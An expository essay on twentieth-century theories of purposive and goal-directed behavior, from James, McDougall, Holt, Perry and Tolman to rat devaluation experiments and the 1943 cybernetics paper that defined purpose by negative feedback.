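# Cybernetic and philosophical theories of purposive behavior and goal-directed systems

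## What is a purposive explanation, and why did it trouble scientists?

A purposive or teleological explanation accounts for something by citing the end it serves or tends toward. "Teleological" comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. Such explanations are common in everyday talk, medicine and biology, but they have no obvious place in physics and chemistry. A chemist explains a reaction by the conditions that came before it and the laws that govern it. In the twentieth century psychologists, engineers, biologists and philosophers tried to say, in terms a natural scientist could accept, what makes behavior purposive, what makes a system goal-directed, and what gives a part its function.

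Theories of purposive behavior had to account for ordinary explanations such as "she is running along the platform to catch the train" and "the heart beats to circulate the blood." The explanation of the heartbeat is an old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) quotes William Harvey, the physician who worked out the circulation of the blood, calling the pumping of blood the heart's "chief function" in 1616.

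### Goals and functions

"The woman runs to catch the train" and "the heart beats to circulate the blood" have the same grammar, but the first explains behavior by a goal and the second by a function. The woman is a whole system, and her goal is the state she tends toward, whether or not she reaches it. She is trying to be aboard the train, so she takes the ramp if the stairs are closed and runs faster if the guard blows his whistle. The heart is part of a larger system, and its function is what it is for within the body, which is to circulate the blood.

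Some things have functions but cannot have goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because antlers are a structure and do not do anything that could be directed toward an end. An activity can have both a function and a goal, and the two may differ. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day and so keep the light around them roughly constant. An experimenter with lamps can establish that light is what the plankton respond to, so steady light is the goal. Wright thought the function was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks escape from predators is more likely. On either view, the behavior's function is to provide a benefit other than steady light.

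Machines also show this division between goals and functions. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) counts a household thermostat as a goal-directed system and assigns its bimetallic strip the function of gauging temperature. The strip bends with heat because its two metals expand at different rates, but it has no goal of its own. Philosophers disagree about how functions relate to goals. Some derive a part's function from the goal of the whole, others from the history that put the part there, and others from what the part contributes to the system now. All of these accounts have to distinguish a part's function from uses it merely happens to have, as when a nose holds up spectacles.

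### Why purpose became suspect

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr listed four reasons why biologists remained uneasy about purpose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his list, teleology seems to require a special life-force, to require causes that work backwards in time, to conflict with mechanistic explanation, and to attribute minds to things that have none. The conflict with mechanism follows from the life-force and the backward causes, so the list reduces to three worries. The natural way to avoid one of them tends to raise another.

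Purposive explanations seem to involve backward causation. If a woman runs at ten past eight to catch a train at a quarter past, the explanation of her running cites her being on the train. Taken literally, a later event accounts for an earlier one. The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow thought this was the chief reason for teleology's bad name. To avoid the problem, their paper *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) defined purpose by negative feedback and left questions of causality aside.

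A more direct reply is that the goal may never come about. The woman can miss her train, and an event that never happens causes nothing, yet "to catch the train" explains her running just as well when she misses it. So the explanation cannot be citing the future event as a cause. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, said that it instead cites her desire to catch the train and her belief that running was the most likely way to do it. She had both before she started to run, so both belong among the prior conditions that any causal explanation lists. Tugby makes a similar point about functions, that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything.

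Explaining the action by a present desire instead of the future train is a convincing answer to backward causation, but it doesn't extend to hearts or tadpoles, which have no desires. Yet a tadpole turns into a frog about as reliably as anything in nature reaches an end. Okasha notes that the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel used this case and argued that nothing in the tadpole's genetic material usefully resembles a belief or a desire. If goals require minds, then much of what biologists say about development and bodily regulation is a figure of speech that projects human motives onto things that lack them.

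Hempel and Oppenheim thought the projection is tempting because people know purposes from their own case, so an explanation by purpose feels like understanding. They answered that a feeling of familiarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound explanation. Relativity theory explains a great deal but feels strange to most people, while many familiar-sounding accounts are metaphors with no general law behind them. This argument leaves open whether goals could be defined without mentioning minds at all, and Hempel and Oppenheim cited the 1943 paper in a footnote as an attempt to do so.

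Vitalists agreed that the future cannot act on the present and that an embryo does not plan. They concluded instead that living things contain a further cause, one that acts in the present but is not physical. The best-known argument for this view came from the German embryologist Hans Driesch, and it began with an experiment whose result he did not expect.

In 1888 the anatomist Wilhelm Roux let a frog's egg divide once, killed one of the two cells with a hot needle, and watched the other grow into half an embryo. The result fit a mechanical picture in which each division gives different cells different parts of a plan. Three years later Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of sea urchin eggs, which survive rough handling, by shaking them. He expected half-larvae. By the first evening a surviving cell had become a hemisphere of about two hundred cells, as the mechanical picture predicted,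 but its edges had started to bend inward. By the next morning it was a complete small sphere swimming in the dish, and it grew into a complete larva, normal except for its size. In further experiments he squeezed eggs between glass plates, so that the cells formed flat sheets and had the wrong neighbors, and normal animals still developed.

Driesch at first expected a mechanical explanation, spent years building one, and turned to vitalism only in 1899, as Bolduc (2023) shows in *On the Heuristic Value of Hans Driesch's Vitalism*.

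1. A machine that builds a body with a definite shape must itself have different parts in different places.
2. Such a machine does not survive if someone removes pieces of it or shuffles them.
3. A later sea-urchin embryo, a hollow ball of about a thousand cells, can yield two whole animals when an experimenter cuts it in half, almost wherever the cut falls. So every sufficiently large piece would have to contain the complete machine.
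4. These possible pieces overlap. Each cell would therefore have to be one component of the machine in one piece, a different component in another, and so on through all of them.

Driesch thought this absurd. He concluded that a non-physical agent, rather than any arrangement of physical parts, directs development. He called this agent "entelechy", a word he borrowed from Aristotle.

Driesch's experiments were sound, but his inference depends on its first step, which ruled out only a machine whose plan is divided among different parts of the embryo. It left open the possibility that every cell carries the whole plan and takes up its role according to its position. Driesch had come close to this idea himself in 1892, when he wrote that a cell's fate is probably a function of its position in the whole. Bolduc traces how later embryologists treated Driesch's result as the problem to solve and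 proposed answers without entelechy, including Charles Child's metabolic gradients and Lewis Wolpert's positional information.

Hempel and Oppenheim rejected entelechy as an explanation because vitalists offered no laws governing it and no way to test claims about it. They did not object to its being unobservable, since gravitational fields cannot be observed directly either. But physicists can test claims about gravitational fields indirectly, and they have laws that state how strong the fields are and how bodies move in them. Without tests or laws, entelechy gave no basis for predicting what any embryo would do next. Still, the embryos had reached the same end from abnormal starting points and after serious interference, and anyone who rejected entelechy had to explain how a purely physical system could do that.

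### Whose purpose is it?

The distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose is much older than these disputes. A knife's purpose is extrinsic because it comes from whoever made the knife or uses it to cut. A plant that grows toward the light seems to have a purpose of its own, an intrinsic one. Aristotle held that a living thing contains both the source of its development and the end toward which it develops. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reads Kant as holding that organisms differ from artifacts because they organize themselves, each part being both means and end for the others. On this reading, Kant also thought that this purposiveness reflects how human minds must understand organisms.

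Both philosophers drew the line between organisms and artifacts, but Rosenblueth and colleagues drew it between some machines and others. A clock has a designer with a purpose, but its hands turn without heading toward any final condition. A gun serves the purpose of whoever fires it, but that person can just as well fire it at random. A torpedo that steers itself toward a ship has what they called an intrinsic purpose, because reaching the target is part of how the device itself performs.

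"Purpose" now has two meanings that are easily confused. It can mean that a system's own behavior is directed toward a goal without anyone steering it, or that the goal is the system's own. The torpedo clearly has purpose in the first sense. Whether it has purpose in the second is much less clear, since a navy built it to sink ships and it gains nothing from sinking them. Nahas argues that the cyberneticists (the researchers who developed the feedback approach) never resolved this ambiguity, and that talk of goals is meaningless unless the goals belong to an agent. We can explain how the torpedo hits a moving ship without settling whose goal it is, but we can't decide whether the torpedo is purposive in the way an animal is.

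### The thermostat, the torpedo and the cat

Most of the theories describe a system by a set of variables, which are quantities that can change over time. The system's state at a moment is the list of its variables' values at that moment. A disturbance is a change, usually from outside, that pushes one or more variables away from the values they would otherwise have had. An equilibrium is a state in which the system stays unless something disturbs it, and it is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

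A heated room illustrates these terms. The variables are the room temperature and whether the heater is on, while the outdoor temperature is imposed from outside. Suppose the heater, if left on, would warm the room to 25 degrees above the outdoor temperature. If it is 5 degrees outside, the room has one equilibrium at 5 degrees with the heater off and another at 30 degrees with it on. Both are uncomfortable. A thermostat that turns the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21 keeps the room between those temperatures, where it would not stay if the heater were always on or always off.

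A cold front that brings the outdoor temperature down to zero is a disturbance. It lowers both equilibria by five degrees, to 0 and 25, but the room still stays between 19 and 21 because the heater runs for more of each hour. At 10 below zero the thermostat fails. The heater never switches off, and the room settles at 15 degrees. The claim that the thermostat "keeps the room at 20 degrees" therefore holds only for a certain range of disturbances. The example also shows why a goal state need not be a single value. Here it is a band two degrees wide, within which the temperature keeps changing.

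Stable equilibrium alone seems too broad a definition of having a goal. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged, but Nagel, for one, did not want to count it as goal-directed.

The torpedo example adds a moving target. The torpedo's variables include its position and heading, and its goal state is contact with the ship. The ship is the goal-object, the thing in the surroundings that the behavior is directed at. A turn by the ship is a disturbance, and the torpedo changes course in response. A thermostat has a goal state but no goal-object in this sense, because its behavior isn't directed at any object in the room.

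The third example is a cat crouching at a mousehole. Unlike the cat described by Rosenblueth and colleagues, which chases a mouse in plain view, this one hardly moves, so an observer can't plot its path or watch it correct errors. The hole may also be empty, in which case there is no mouse for the behavior to be related to. Most people would still readily say that the cat is waiting for a mouse and not just resting.

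A theory of goal-directedness that covers the thermostat, the torpedo and the cat cannot rely on future causes, a vital agent or, at least for the two machines, a mind. It has to explain goal-directedness by how such systems behave when circumstances change, or by how their parts fit together. The theories differ on which observable or structural fact makes something goal-directed.

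## How did early psychologists recognise purpose in behavior?

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card forever, although a short detour around its edge would take them to the magnet. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs over it or finds another way round. James described the difference as Romeo having a fixed end and varying means.

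He made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rise through water, and if an upturned jar blocks their way they stay lodged under it. A frog that needs air explores, swims back down and comes up outside the rim.

Without the wall, Romeo's path looks just like that of the filings. James's criterion therefore depends on what something would do if circumstances were different, and an observer can apply it only after placing an obstacle in the way or waiting for one. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite later based a definition of goal-directedness on this ability to reach the same goal in different circumstances, which he called plasticity.

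James took his criterion to be a mark of mind. He thought that when an intelligent agent's circumstances change, its idea of the end helps determine what it does next. He knew that a useful result alone is much weaker evidence of mind, since most people attribute digestion and plant growth to blind mechanism. Before physiologists credited a frog's spinal cord with intelligence, they required the useful result to persist after a change in the machinery that produced it.

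Their standard case was a headless frog that uses its right foot to wipe acid off its right knee. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a mere trigger could not produce this switch, because pulling the trigger for one barrel of a shotgun doesn't fire the other barrel when the first is empty. James reported their argument without endorsing it, and noted that sometimes the stump just waves in the air. Still, if a headless frog can vary its means to a fixed end, then either its spinal cord has a mind or something without a mind can meet James's criterion for having one.

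### McDougall's marks of purpose

The British psychologist William McDougall, who took up the William James chair at Harvard in 1920, continued to connect purpose with mind. His main opponent was John B. Watson, the founder of behaviorism, who wanted psychology to study only what an outside observer can record. In *Fundamentals of Psychology*, part of their published debate, McDougall (1929) imagined Watson sticking a pin into McDougall's finger. The hand jerks away, as a thousand other hands would. When Watson does it again, McDougall keeps his hand still and smiles at him. McDougall thought an observer who refused to ask him about it could make no use of this new fact. He wanted psychologists to use both people's reports of their experience and the facts of behavior.

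Animals give no such reports, so there the evidence has to come from behavior. In his *Outline of Psychology* (1923) McDougall listed the marks by which an observer can recognize purposive behavior:

1. The animal moves with some spontaneity.
2. Its activity continues after the stimulus that started it has gone.
3. It varies the direction of its movements as it continues.
4. It stops once its movements have brought about a particular kind of change in its situation.
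5. It prepares for the situation that its action is helping to bring about.
6. Its behavior becomes more effective with repetition under similar conditions.

He added that a purposive act involves the whole animal, whereas a reflex involves only part of it.

Persistence includes both continuing after the stimulus has gone and stopping only at a particular result. Variation includes changing direction and also improvement with practice, in which the animal varies its movements over many trials and gradually drops those that fail. Spontaneity and preparation fit neither category.

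Persistence or variation alone is weak evidence of purpose. A stone rolling downhill keeps going until it reaches the bottom, and a leaf in the wind keeps changing direction. The combination is more convincing, as in an experiment by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. He shut a hungry kitten in a cage with food outside. For eight or ten minutes it kept changing its movements, clawing, biting and squeezing at whatever it could reach, until one of them happened to catch a loop of wire or lift a latch that opened the door. Then it went out and ate.

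### Holt's swimming animal

Several American philosophers and psychologists shared Watson's wish for an objective science but thought he had abandoned the concept of purpose too quickly. The boldest of them, Edwin Holt of Harvard, set out to build purpose from reflexes alone in *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics* (1915).

Holt imagined a small water animal with an eye-spot on each side of its front end and a fin on each side of its back end. A nerve connects each eye-spot to the fin on the opposite side. Light on the right eye-spot makes the left fin beat, which turns the animal to the right, like a rowboat with one oar. This reflex alone would make the animal spin, but once it has turned far enough for light to reach the left eye-spot, the right fin starts beating too, and the animal swims straight toward the light. If the light moves, the animal turns and follows it. Holt then added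 a heat-sensitive spot that stops the fins when the water gets too hot, so the animal doesn't follow the light into water that would kill it.

Holt thought the two crossed reflexes had already produced something new. He said that we can understand a rocket's flight by looking only inside the rocket, but we have to mention the light to explain what the swimming animal is doing. He defined behavior as the release of stored energy in a way that depends on something outside the mechanism releasing it, and he held that purpose is exactly the same thing.

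Holt also tested which object matters to a behavior by asking what one could remove without changing the behavior. Strictly, a river flows toward the next lower level of ground, not toward the sea, because its course would stay the same if the sea were gone. Holt applied the same reasoning to a hen that clucks to her chicks when she sees a hawk. She stops if someone shoots the hawk or takes the chicks away, so she must be responding to a situation that includes both.

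Holt's definition is much weaker than James's criterion. If someone lowers a sheet of glass between the swimming animal and the light, both eye-spots still receive equal light, both fins keep beating, and the animal pushes against the glass just as the filings push against the card. The animal also follows a moving light, just as filings follow a moving magnet. The remaining difference is that the animal powers its movements with its own stored energy, which the light only releases and steers. That has little to do with finding another way when the first one fails.

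### Perry's adjustments and the missing pin

Ralph Barton Perry, another Harvard philosopher, doubted that anything so simple should be called purpose. A body that slows to a halt tends toward rest, but it doesn't slow down for the sake of resting. Perry argued in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) that an event happens for the sake of a result only if the fact that it has that result, rather than some other, helps explain why it happens.

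He then looked at a more promising class of processes, in which an organism responds to changes so as to keep some outcome constant. The simplest is compensatory adjustment, which Perry wrote as

O₁ + Eₐ − Oᵣ = O₁

Here O₁ is the organism's normal state, Eₐ is the effect of the environment on it, and Oᵣ is the effect of its response. The equation holds only when the response cancels the disturbance. When working muscles give off too much carbon dioxide, for instance, faster breathing brings the level back down. Perry required the organism to draw on its own reserve of energy, which excludes a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. He also distinguished maintaining an equilibrium from reaching one. An ordinary clock reaches equilibrium by running down, whereas a clock that rewound its own spring whenever the tension ran out would maintain one.

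According to Nahas's history of these debates, Perry recognized two further kinds of adjustment. In progressive adjustment, the organism creates and maintains new equilibria, as in growth. In preparatory adjustment, it acts before the disturbance arrives. Perry thought all three kinds had the same structure: the response changes with the environment, and the result stays constant. He allowed that someone might find it useful to call them purposive, but he saw no reason to say that the response occurred *in order to* produce the result, and so no reason to speak of means and ends.

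Perry said that this requires learning. In an animal that is learning, he distinguished a higher propensity, which keeps the animal trying and determines what counts as success, from the lower propensities, which are the particular things it tries. The kitten's higher propensity is to get out, and its lower ones are to claw, bite and squeeze. Once the kitten has learned to go straight to the loop, pulling it is a means in the full sense, because the kitten has selected that act for its success in opening the door.

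Perry's account has the advantage of explaining why the act occurs, but it excludes many cases. Under his account, an animal that struggles out of a trap on its first attempt and never meets another has neither a means nor an end.

In 1918 Perry raised a problem for Holt's view that behavior must be directed at something in the surroundings. Someone can hunt for a pin when there is none in the room. The search isn't a response to any particular pin, and it would go on in the same way whether or not there was one to find. Perry answered that the pin is a hypothetical complement to the search, like a key that may not exist but would fit a certain lock if it did. Later critics of cybernetics used cases like this, where the goal is missing, to argue against the feedback theory.

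Perry's answer seems right as a description of hunting, but it gives up what had made Holt's theory attractive, which was that Holt could point to the object of the behavior, the light. Because Perry can't point to the pin, he has to say what the search is for by describing the searcher's propensity. Nahas complains that Perry never made clear what a propensity is. Sometimes it sounds like an impulse, and sometimes like an effort or even a kind of mental map. The behaviorist Clark Hull later attacked the notion fiercely.

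### Tolman: seen or inferred?

Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley who had studied with both Holt and Perry, thought Perry's criterion for purpose was too strict. In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), Tolman argued that the kitten is purposive on its first trial because it "hits about until it gets out", whether or not it gets out faster on the next trial.

Tolman explained the behavior of a hungry cat in a cage at two levels. Hunger sets up a "determining adjustment", an internal state that makes certain acts more likely, in this case clawing, biting and squeezing. The cat performs these acts one after another until one leads to food, a feature Tolman later called "persistence until". Eating then removes the hunger that set up the adjustment. Tolman treated the adjustment as the purpose and the acts as the means. He also insisted that the whole process was mechanical, and that someone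 who knew enough about the cat and the cage could predict every movement.

To use it, though, an observer has to know which stopping point counts. Tolman pointed out that the kitten may also stop without fulfilling its purpose, because it is exhausted or because its bruises have frightened it so badly that it hides when the door opens. He separated success from giving up by asking whether one of the kitten's acts had removed the stimulus behind the determining adjustment. An observer can't see this directly in the kitten's movements, because the adjustment is inside the kitten.

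By his main book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), Tolman had moved back toward Perry. He now emphasized docility, a word Perry had used before him. Tolman used it to mean an animal's readiness to try alternatives and settle on the more efficient ones. If a rat drops a long route to food when it discovers a shorter one, its behavior is docile with respect to reaching the food, and Tolman took this as the sign of a purpose. Docility helps distinguish goals from mere stopping points. A frightened kitten may end up hiding in a corner, but it doesn't get better at reaching the corner over repeated trials.

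In the 1920s, Tolman and McDougall disagreed about whether an observer sees purpose or infers it. McDougall openly inferred it, treating behavior as evidence of a striving mind. Tolman objected in 1925 that purpose was in the behavior itself, as plain to an observer as the animal's speed or direction. This mattered to him as a behaviorist, because anything behind behavior looked like the private mental life that behaviorists had promised to do without.

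Tolman's student Zing-Yang Kuo replied that Tolman was inferring purposes too, without admitting it. Kuo had a good case, because an observer sees only one kitten making one series of movements, and the claim that it would have kept trying if the latch had stuck goes beyond what the observer saw. In 1928 Tolman conceded that he inferred purposes but, as Nahas reports, denied that this made them mentalistic, since he did not define them by how they feel to the animal.

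Having to infer purpose was only a limited setback, since physicists also have to infer gravitational fields. But an inference needs evidence that could count against it, and ordinary observation of a trained animal often provides very little. For example, a rat that presses a lever to get food and one that presses it from habit can make the same movements at the same rate.

### Swimming rats and spoiled food

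Researchers got better evidence by changing the movements an animal had to make. In an experiment published in 1930, Tolman's student D. A. Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a maze to reach food. He then installed a raised floor, so that the rats had to wade. If they had learned a fixed series of swimming strokes, they should have had to relearn the maze. According to *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's *The Things We Do* (2000), they adjusted in a single run and then did as well as before.

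The result shows that the rats had learned more than a chain of muscle movements. The chapter concludes that they had learned where the food was and how to get there, but the experiment can't show that much. A rat that had learned only to go left at one corner and right at the next could also switch from swimming to wading. The result also doesn't establish that the rats were going through the maze to get the food.

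Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested that question directly in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Their method, now called outcome devaluation, was to make a reward unattractive and then check whether the animal still worked for it. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind free, whether or not they pressed. The researchers then fed the rats away from the lever, using lithium chloride to make some ill after eating the earned pellets and others ill after eating the free ones. Each group came to reject the pellets that had preceded its illness. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food.

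One group of rats had come to dislike the pellets they had worked for, and they pressed the lever less than the other group. Illness alone can't explain this, because both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, because no pellets arrived. They must have combined what they had learned earlier, that pressing brings this food, with their new dislike of it. If reward only strengthened a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, as the older theory held, a later change in the food's value would have made no difference. The experiment comes close to meeting Perry's requirement that an act's having one result rather than another should help to explain why it occurs.

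More training can remove the effect. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Spoiling the food reduced pressing in the first group, but the second group went on pressing for food they would no longer eat. Dickinson proposed that an animal learns what its action achieves by noticing that more pressing brings more food. Early in training, its rate of pressing varies, and the supply of food varies with it. A well-practiced rat presses so steadily that it has little chance to notice the connection, so it comes to press out of habit.

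Recent reviewers still treat devaluation as the standard test of whether an action is goal-directed, but they are more cautious about habits. In *Context, Attention, and the Switch Between Habit and Goal-Direction in Behavior*, Mark Bouton (2021) reviewed evidence that habits are not permanent, since a surprising reward or a change of surroundings can make a well-practiced action sensitive to its outcome again. Poppy Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Making Habits Measurable Beyond What They Are Not*, criticized diagnosing a habit merely because devaluation has no effect, since an animal may keep pressing for other reasons. The effect of extra training is also hard to reproduce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits in the laboratory in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018).

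A positive result is easier to interpret than a negative one. If spoiling the food makes the rat press less, the rat was pressing partly to get the food. If it keeps pressing, it may be acting from habit, or the experimenter may have missed some other goal.

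## How did the 1943 cybernetics paper define purpose by negative feedback?

The psychologists had looked for purpose in cats and rats, but Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted a definition that also covered machines. The idea grew out of work early in the Second World War, when Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, up to 20 seconds after firing. According to Najafi and Galison (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, the device never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, but it led Wiener to treat both the pilot and the gunner as self-correcting devices.

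Engineers had built self-correcting devices long before the war. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) describes the governor on James Watt's steam engine, in which two balls swing outward as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. Pickering argues in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the new step in 1943 was to extend this kind of analysis to animals and intentional human action.

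### Studying an object from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues began by distinguishing two ways to study an object. The behavioristic method considers only inputs, which are outside events that change the object, and outputs, which are changes the object makes in its surroundings. The functional method examines the object's internal structure. "Functional" here refers to how a thing is built and works, not to what its parts are for. To study a torpedo, for example, a person using the behavioristic method would record how its course changes when its target ship turns, while a person using the functional method would open the casing and examine the mechanism.

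Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow preferred the behavioristic method for classifying behavior because it applies to animals and machines in the same way, although the two are very different inside. A human eye takes in a whole scene at once with about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods, whereas the television equipment of the time scanned an image point by point, as if it had a single cone. But an animal and a machine can both follow a moving light, and an observer can describe their behavior in the same terms. Holt and Perry had already tied purpose to behavior in this way, and Nahas notes that Wiener had attended their seminars at Harvard.

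"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behavior as any change in an object that an observer can detect from outside. That covers almost everything, so the paper narrows it with a series of divisions.

### From behavior to purpose

In the 1943 paper, behavior is active if the object supplies the energy for its output, and passive if it doesn't. A thrown stone is passive because its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because, although it steers, its energy comes from the moving air. Only active behavior can be purposeful in this scheme, which is odd because a hawk circling in search of prey seems to have a purpose whether or not it flaps its wings. A 1950 reply to a critic allowed for passive purposeful behavior.

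"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal" and random otherwise. It defines a goal as "a final condition" in which the behaving object has "a definite correlation" in space or time with another object or event. "Correlation" has no statistical meaning here. For a torpedo, the final condition is contact with its target ship.

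The phrase "may be interpreted" weakens the definition, because an imaginative observer can interpret almost any process as heading toward a goal. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow saw this and appealed to physiology. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses to drink, but not which muscles to contract or in what order. They concluded that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not a matter of interpretation. They also suggested that experimenters who stimulate the brain's motor regions fail to reproduce voluntary action because the stimulus triggers the movement without triggering a purpose.

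This is a reasonable argument that people have purposes, but an observer can't use it to identify which machines have them. It also relies on what people know about their own choices, which a record of inputs and outputs doesn't contain. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow conceded that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful.

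Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then applied their definition of purpose to machines. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. Clocks and guns are not purposeful either, because they don't direct themselves toward a final condition. A self-steering torpedo does, so it counts as purposeful. Engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for such machines.

The claim that a clock's behavior is not purposeful can be challenged, because a good clock keeps a correlation in time with the sun. But a clock that is ten minutes slow stays ten minutes slow, and a gun pointing left of its target stays there until someone moves it, whereas a target-seeking torpedo pointing left of the ship turns right. This difference is easier to check than whether something has a "final condition", and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" bases its next division of behavior on it.

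### Feedback and the striking snake

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls purposeful behavior "teleological" when negative feedback controls it. In negative feedback, the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does, holding back outputs that would otherwise carry it past the goal. Engineers also used "feedback" more broadly, for any device that returns some of its output as input. An amplifier can do this with positive feedback, which adds to the incoming signal and corrects nothing. The paper uses the word only in the narrower sense.

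One of the paper's examples is a machine that steers toward a moving light, using the light's direction and intensity. An observer can test for feedback without opening the machine, by moving the light and seeing whether the machine turns.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave a snake striking at a frog as one example of purposeful behavior without feedback. They argued that the strike is so fast that a nerve impulse probably has no time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles before the movement ends. Another example is a machine that is set to hit a lamp but can't detect light.

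Just before these examples, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behavior "may be considered to require negative feed-back". The examples appear to contradict this statement. If it is true, the snake's strike either has no purpose or involves feedback.

Nahas suggests that the authors used "feedback" loosely in that sentence. They went on to explain that some signal from the goal is needed *at some time*. The snake sees the frog before it strikes, so a signal from the frog starts and directs the movement. Feedback behavior in the strict sense needs such signals during the movement. This reading fits the snake, but a signal that arrives before the movement doesn't correct any error in it. The reading doesn't fit the light-blind machine, which never receives a signal from the lamp.

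Looking at a longer stretch of behavior also removes the contradiction, though "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" doesn't mention this solution. The snake turns toward the frog before it strikes, and it may strike again if it misses. The person who sets the machine can look at the lamp while aiming. Each strike or run is then one uncorrected step in a longer process that does correct errors. This covers both examples, but it makes the person part of the purposeful system, so the machine alone, which can't sense light, would have no more purpose than a gun.

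A more radical reply is that the strike does involve feedback. In a mailing-list post in *Objections to PCT*, the control theorist William Powers (1992) called the claim that feedback is too slow for many behaviors a myth that goes back to cybernetics. He argued that feedback starts as soon as an action does, not after it ends. The snake might, for instance, sense the position of its muscles during the strike. That could keep the strike on its planned path, but it wouldn't redirect the snake toward a frog that had jumped away.

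The simplest reading is that the paper overstates its case when it says all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback. At its end, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" applies "teleological" only to behavior controlled by the difference between the object's present state and its final state. On this reading, the snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological. The paper precisely defines only teleological behavior, and whether behavior counts as purposeful still depends on how an observer may interpret it.

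### Prediction

The last division is between predictive and non-predictive feedback behavior. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and there is no evidence that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is about to be.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ranks predictions by order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it has to anticipate only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, of both the target's path and the stone's. An anti-aircraft gunner must likewise predict the paths of the aircraft and the shell. The paper classes shooting with a sling or a bow and arrow as requiring still higher orders of prediction.

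An animal's senses and the organization of its nervous system limit what it can predict. The authors thought that a bloodhound on a trail makes no predictions, because a scent carries information about distance but not about time. They guessed, without offering experiments as support, that rats and dogs can't make predictions of the third or fourth order, and that this might partly separate humans from other mammals.

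### When correction makes the error worse

Negative feedback doesn't guarantee that a system reaches its goal. A simple numerical example, which is not from the paper, shows why. Suppose a device measures its error at each step and makes a correction equal to a fraction *k* of it. Then

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error

Suppose the error starts at 10. If *k* is 0.5, it shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If *k* is 2.5, the error becomes −15, then 22.5, then −33.75. The sign changes because the device passes its target each time, and each miss is larger than the last. If *k* is 1.5, the device also overshoots, but the errors shrink, from 10 to −5 to 2.5. The error shrinks toward zero only if *k* is between 0 and 2. Both the successful device and the runaway one respond to errors by moving back toward the target, and they differ only in how strongly they respond.

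Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in their light-seeking machine. The light moves, and the machine turns to follow it but overshoots so far that it ends up further off course than before. It then receives a stronger signal to turn back and overshoots by even more on the other side. The swings grow until the machine misses the light altogether. Corrections that are too strong or too late can cause this. A correction that arrives late enough pushes the machine in the direction it is already moving, so feedback meant to be negative acts as positive feedback.

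Wiener later worked out the mathematics. Suppose a motor multiplies its input by *A*, and the feedback subtracts λ times the motor's output from the incoming signal *X*. Then

output = *AX* / (1 + λ*A*)

Wiener gives no numbers here, but if *A* is 100 and λ is 0.1, the output is about 9.1 times the signal. If a heavy load cuts *A* to 50, the output falls only to about 8.3 times the signal, whereas without feedback it would have halved. The main advantage of negative feedback is that the result stays nearly the same when conditions change. But the feedback can't always be made stronger. Wiener showed that if the motor simply passes on its input after a fixed delay, λ has to stay below 1. Above that limit, each correction is larger than the deviation that caused it, so the swings grow.

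Sometimes no single strength of feedback works. In one of Wiener's examples, a gyrocompass steers a ship, and the rudder keeps turning as long as the ship is off course. By the time the ship is back on course, the rudder is at a sharp angle and makes the ship overshoot. A second feedback loop solves this by measuring the rudder's position and keeping its angle in proportion to how far the ship is off course.

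### The cerebellar patient

Wiener recalled that he and Bigelow took this idea to Rosenblueth and asked whether there is a disorder in which a patient who tries to do something like pick up a pencil overshoots and starts to swing out of control. Rosenblueth answered at once that there is. Physicians call it purpose tremor, and it often accompanies damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.

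A patient with cerebellar damage shows no obvious problem at rest. But when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings from side to side, and the swings grow as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. Because this resembles a machine overshooting its target, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. By 1948 Wiener was more cautious, writing that the cerebellum probably helps to keep muscular responses in proportion to the body's signals about its own position.

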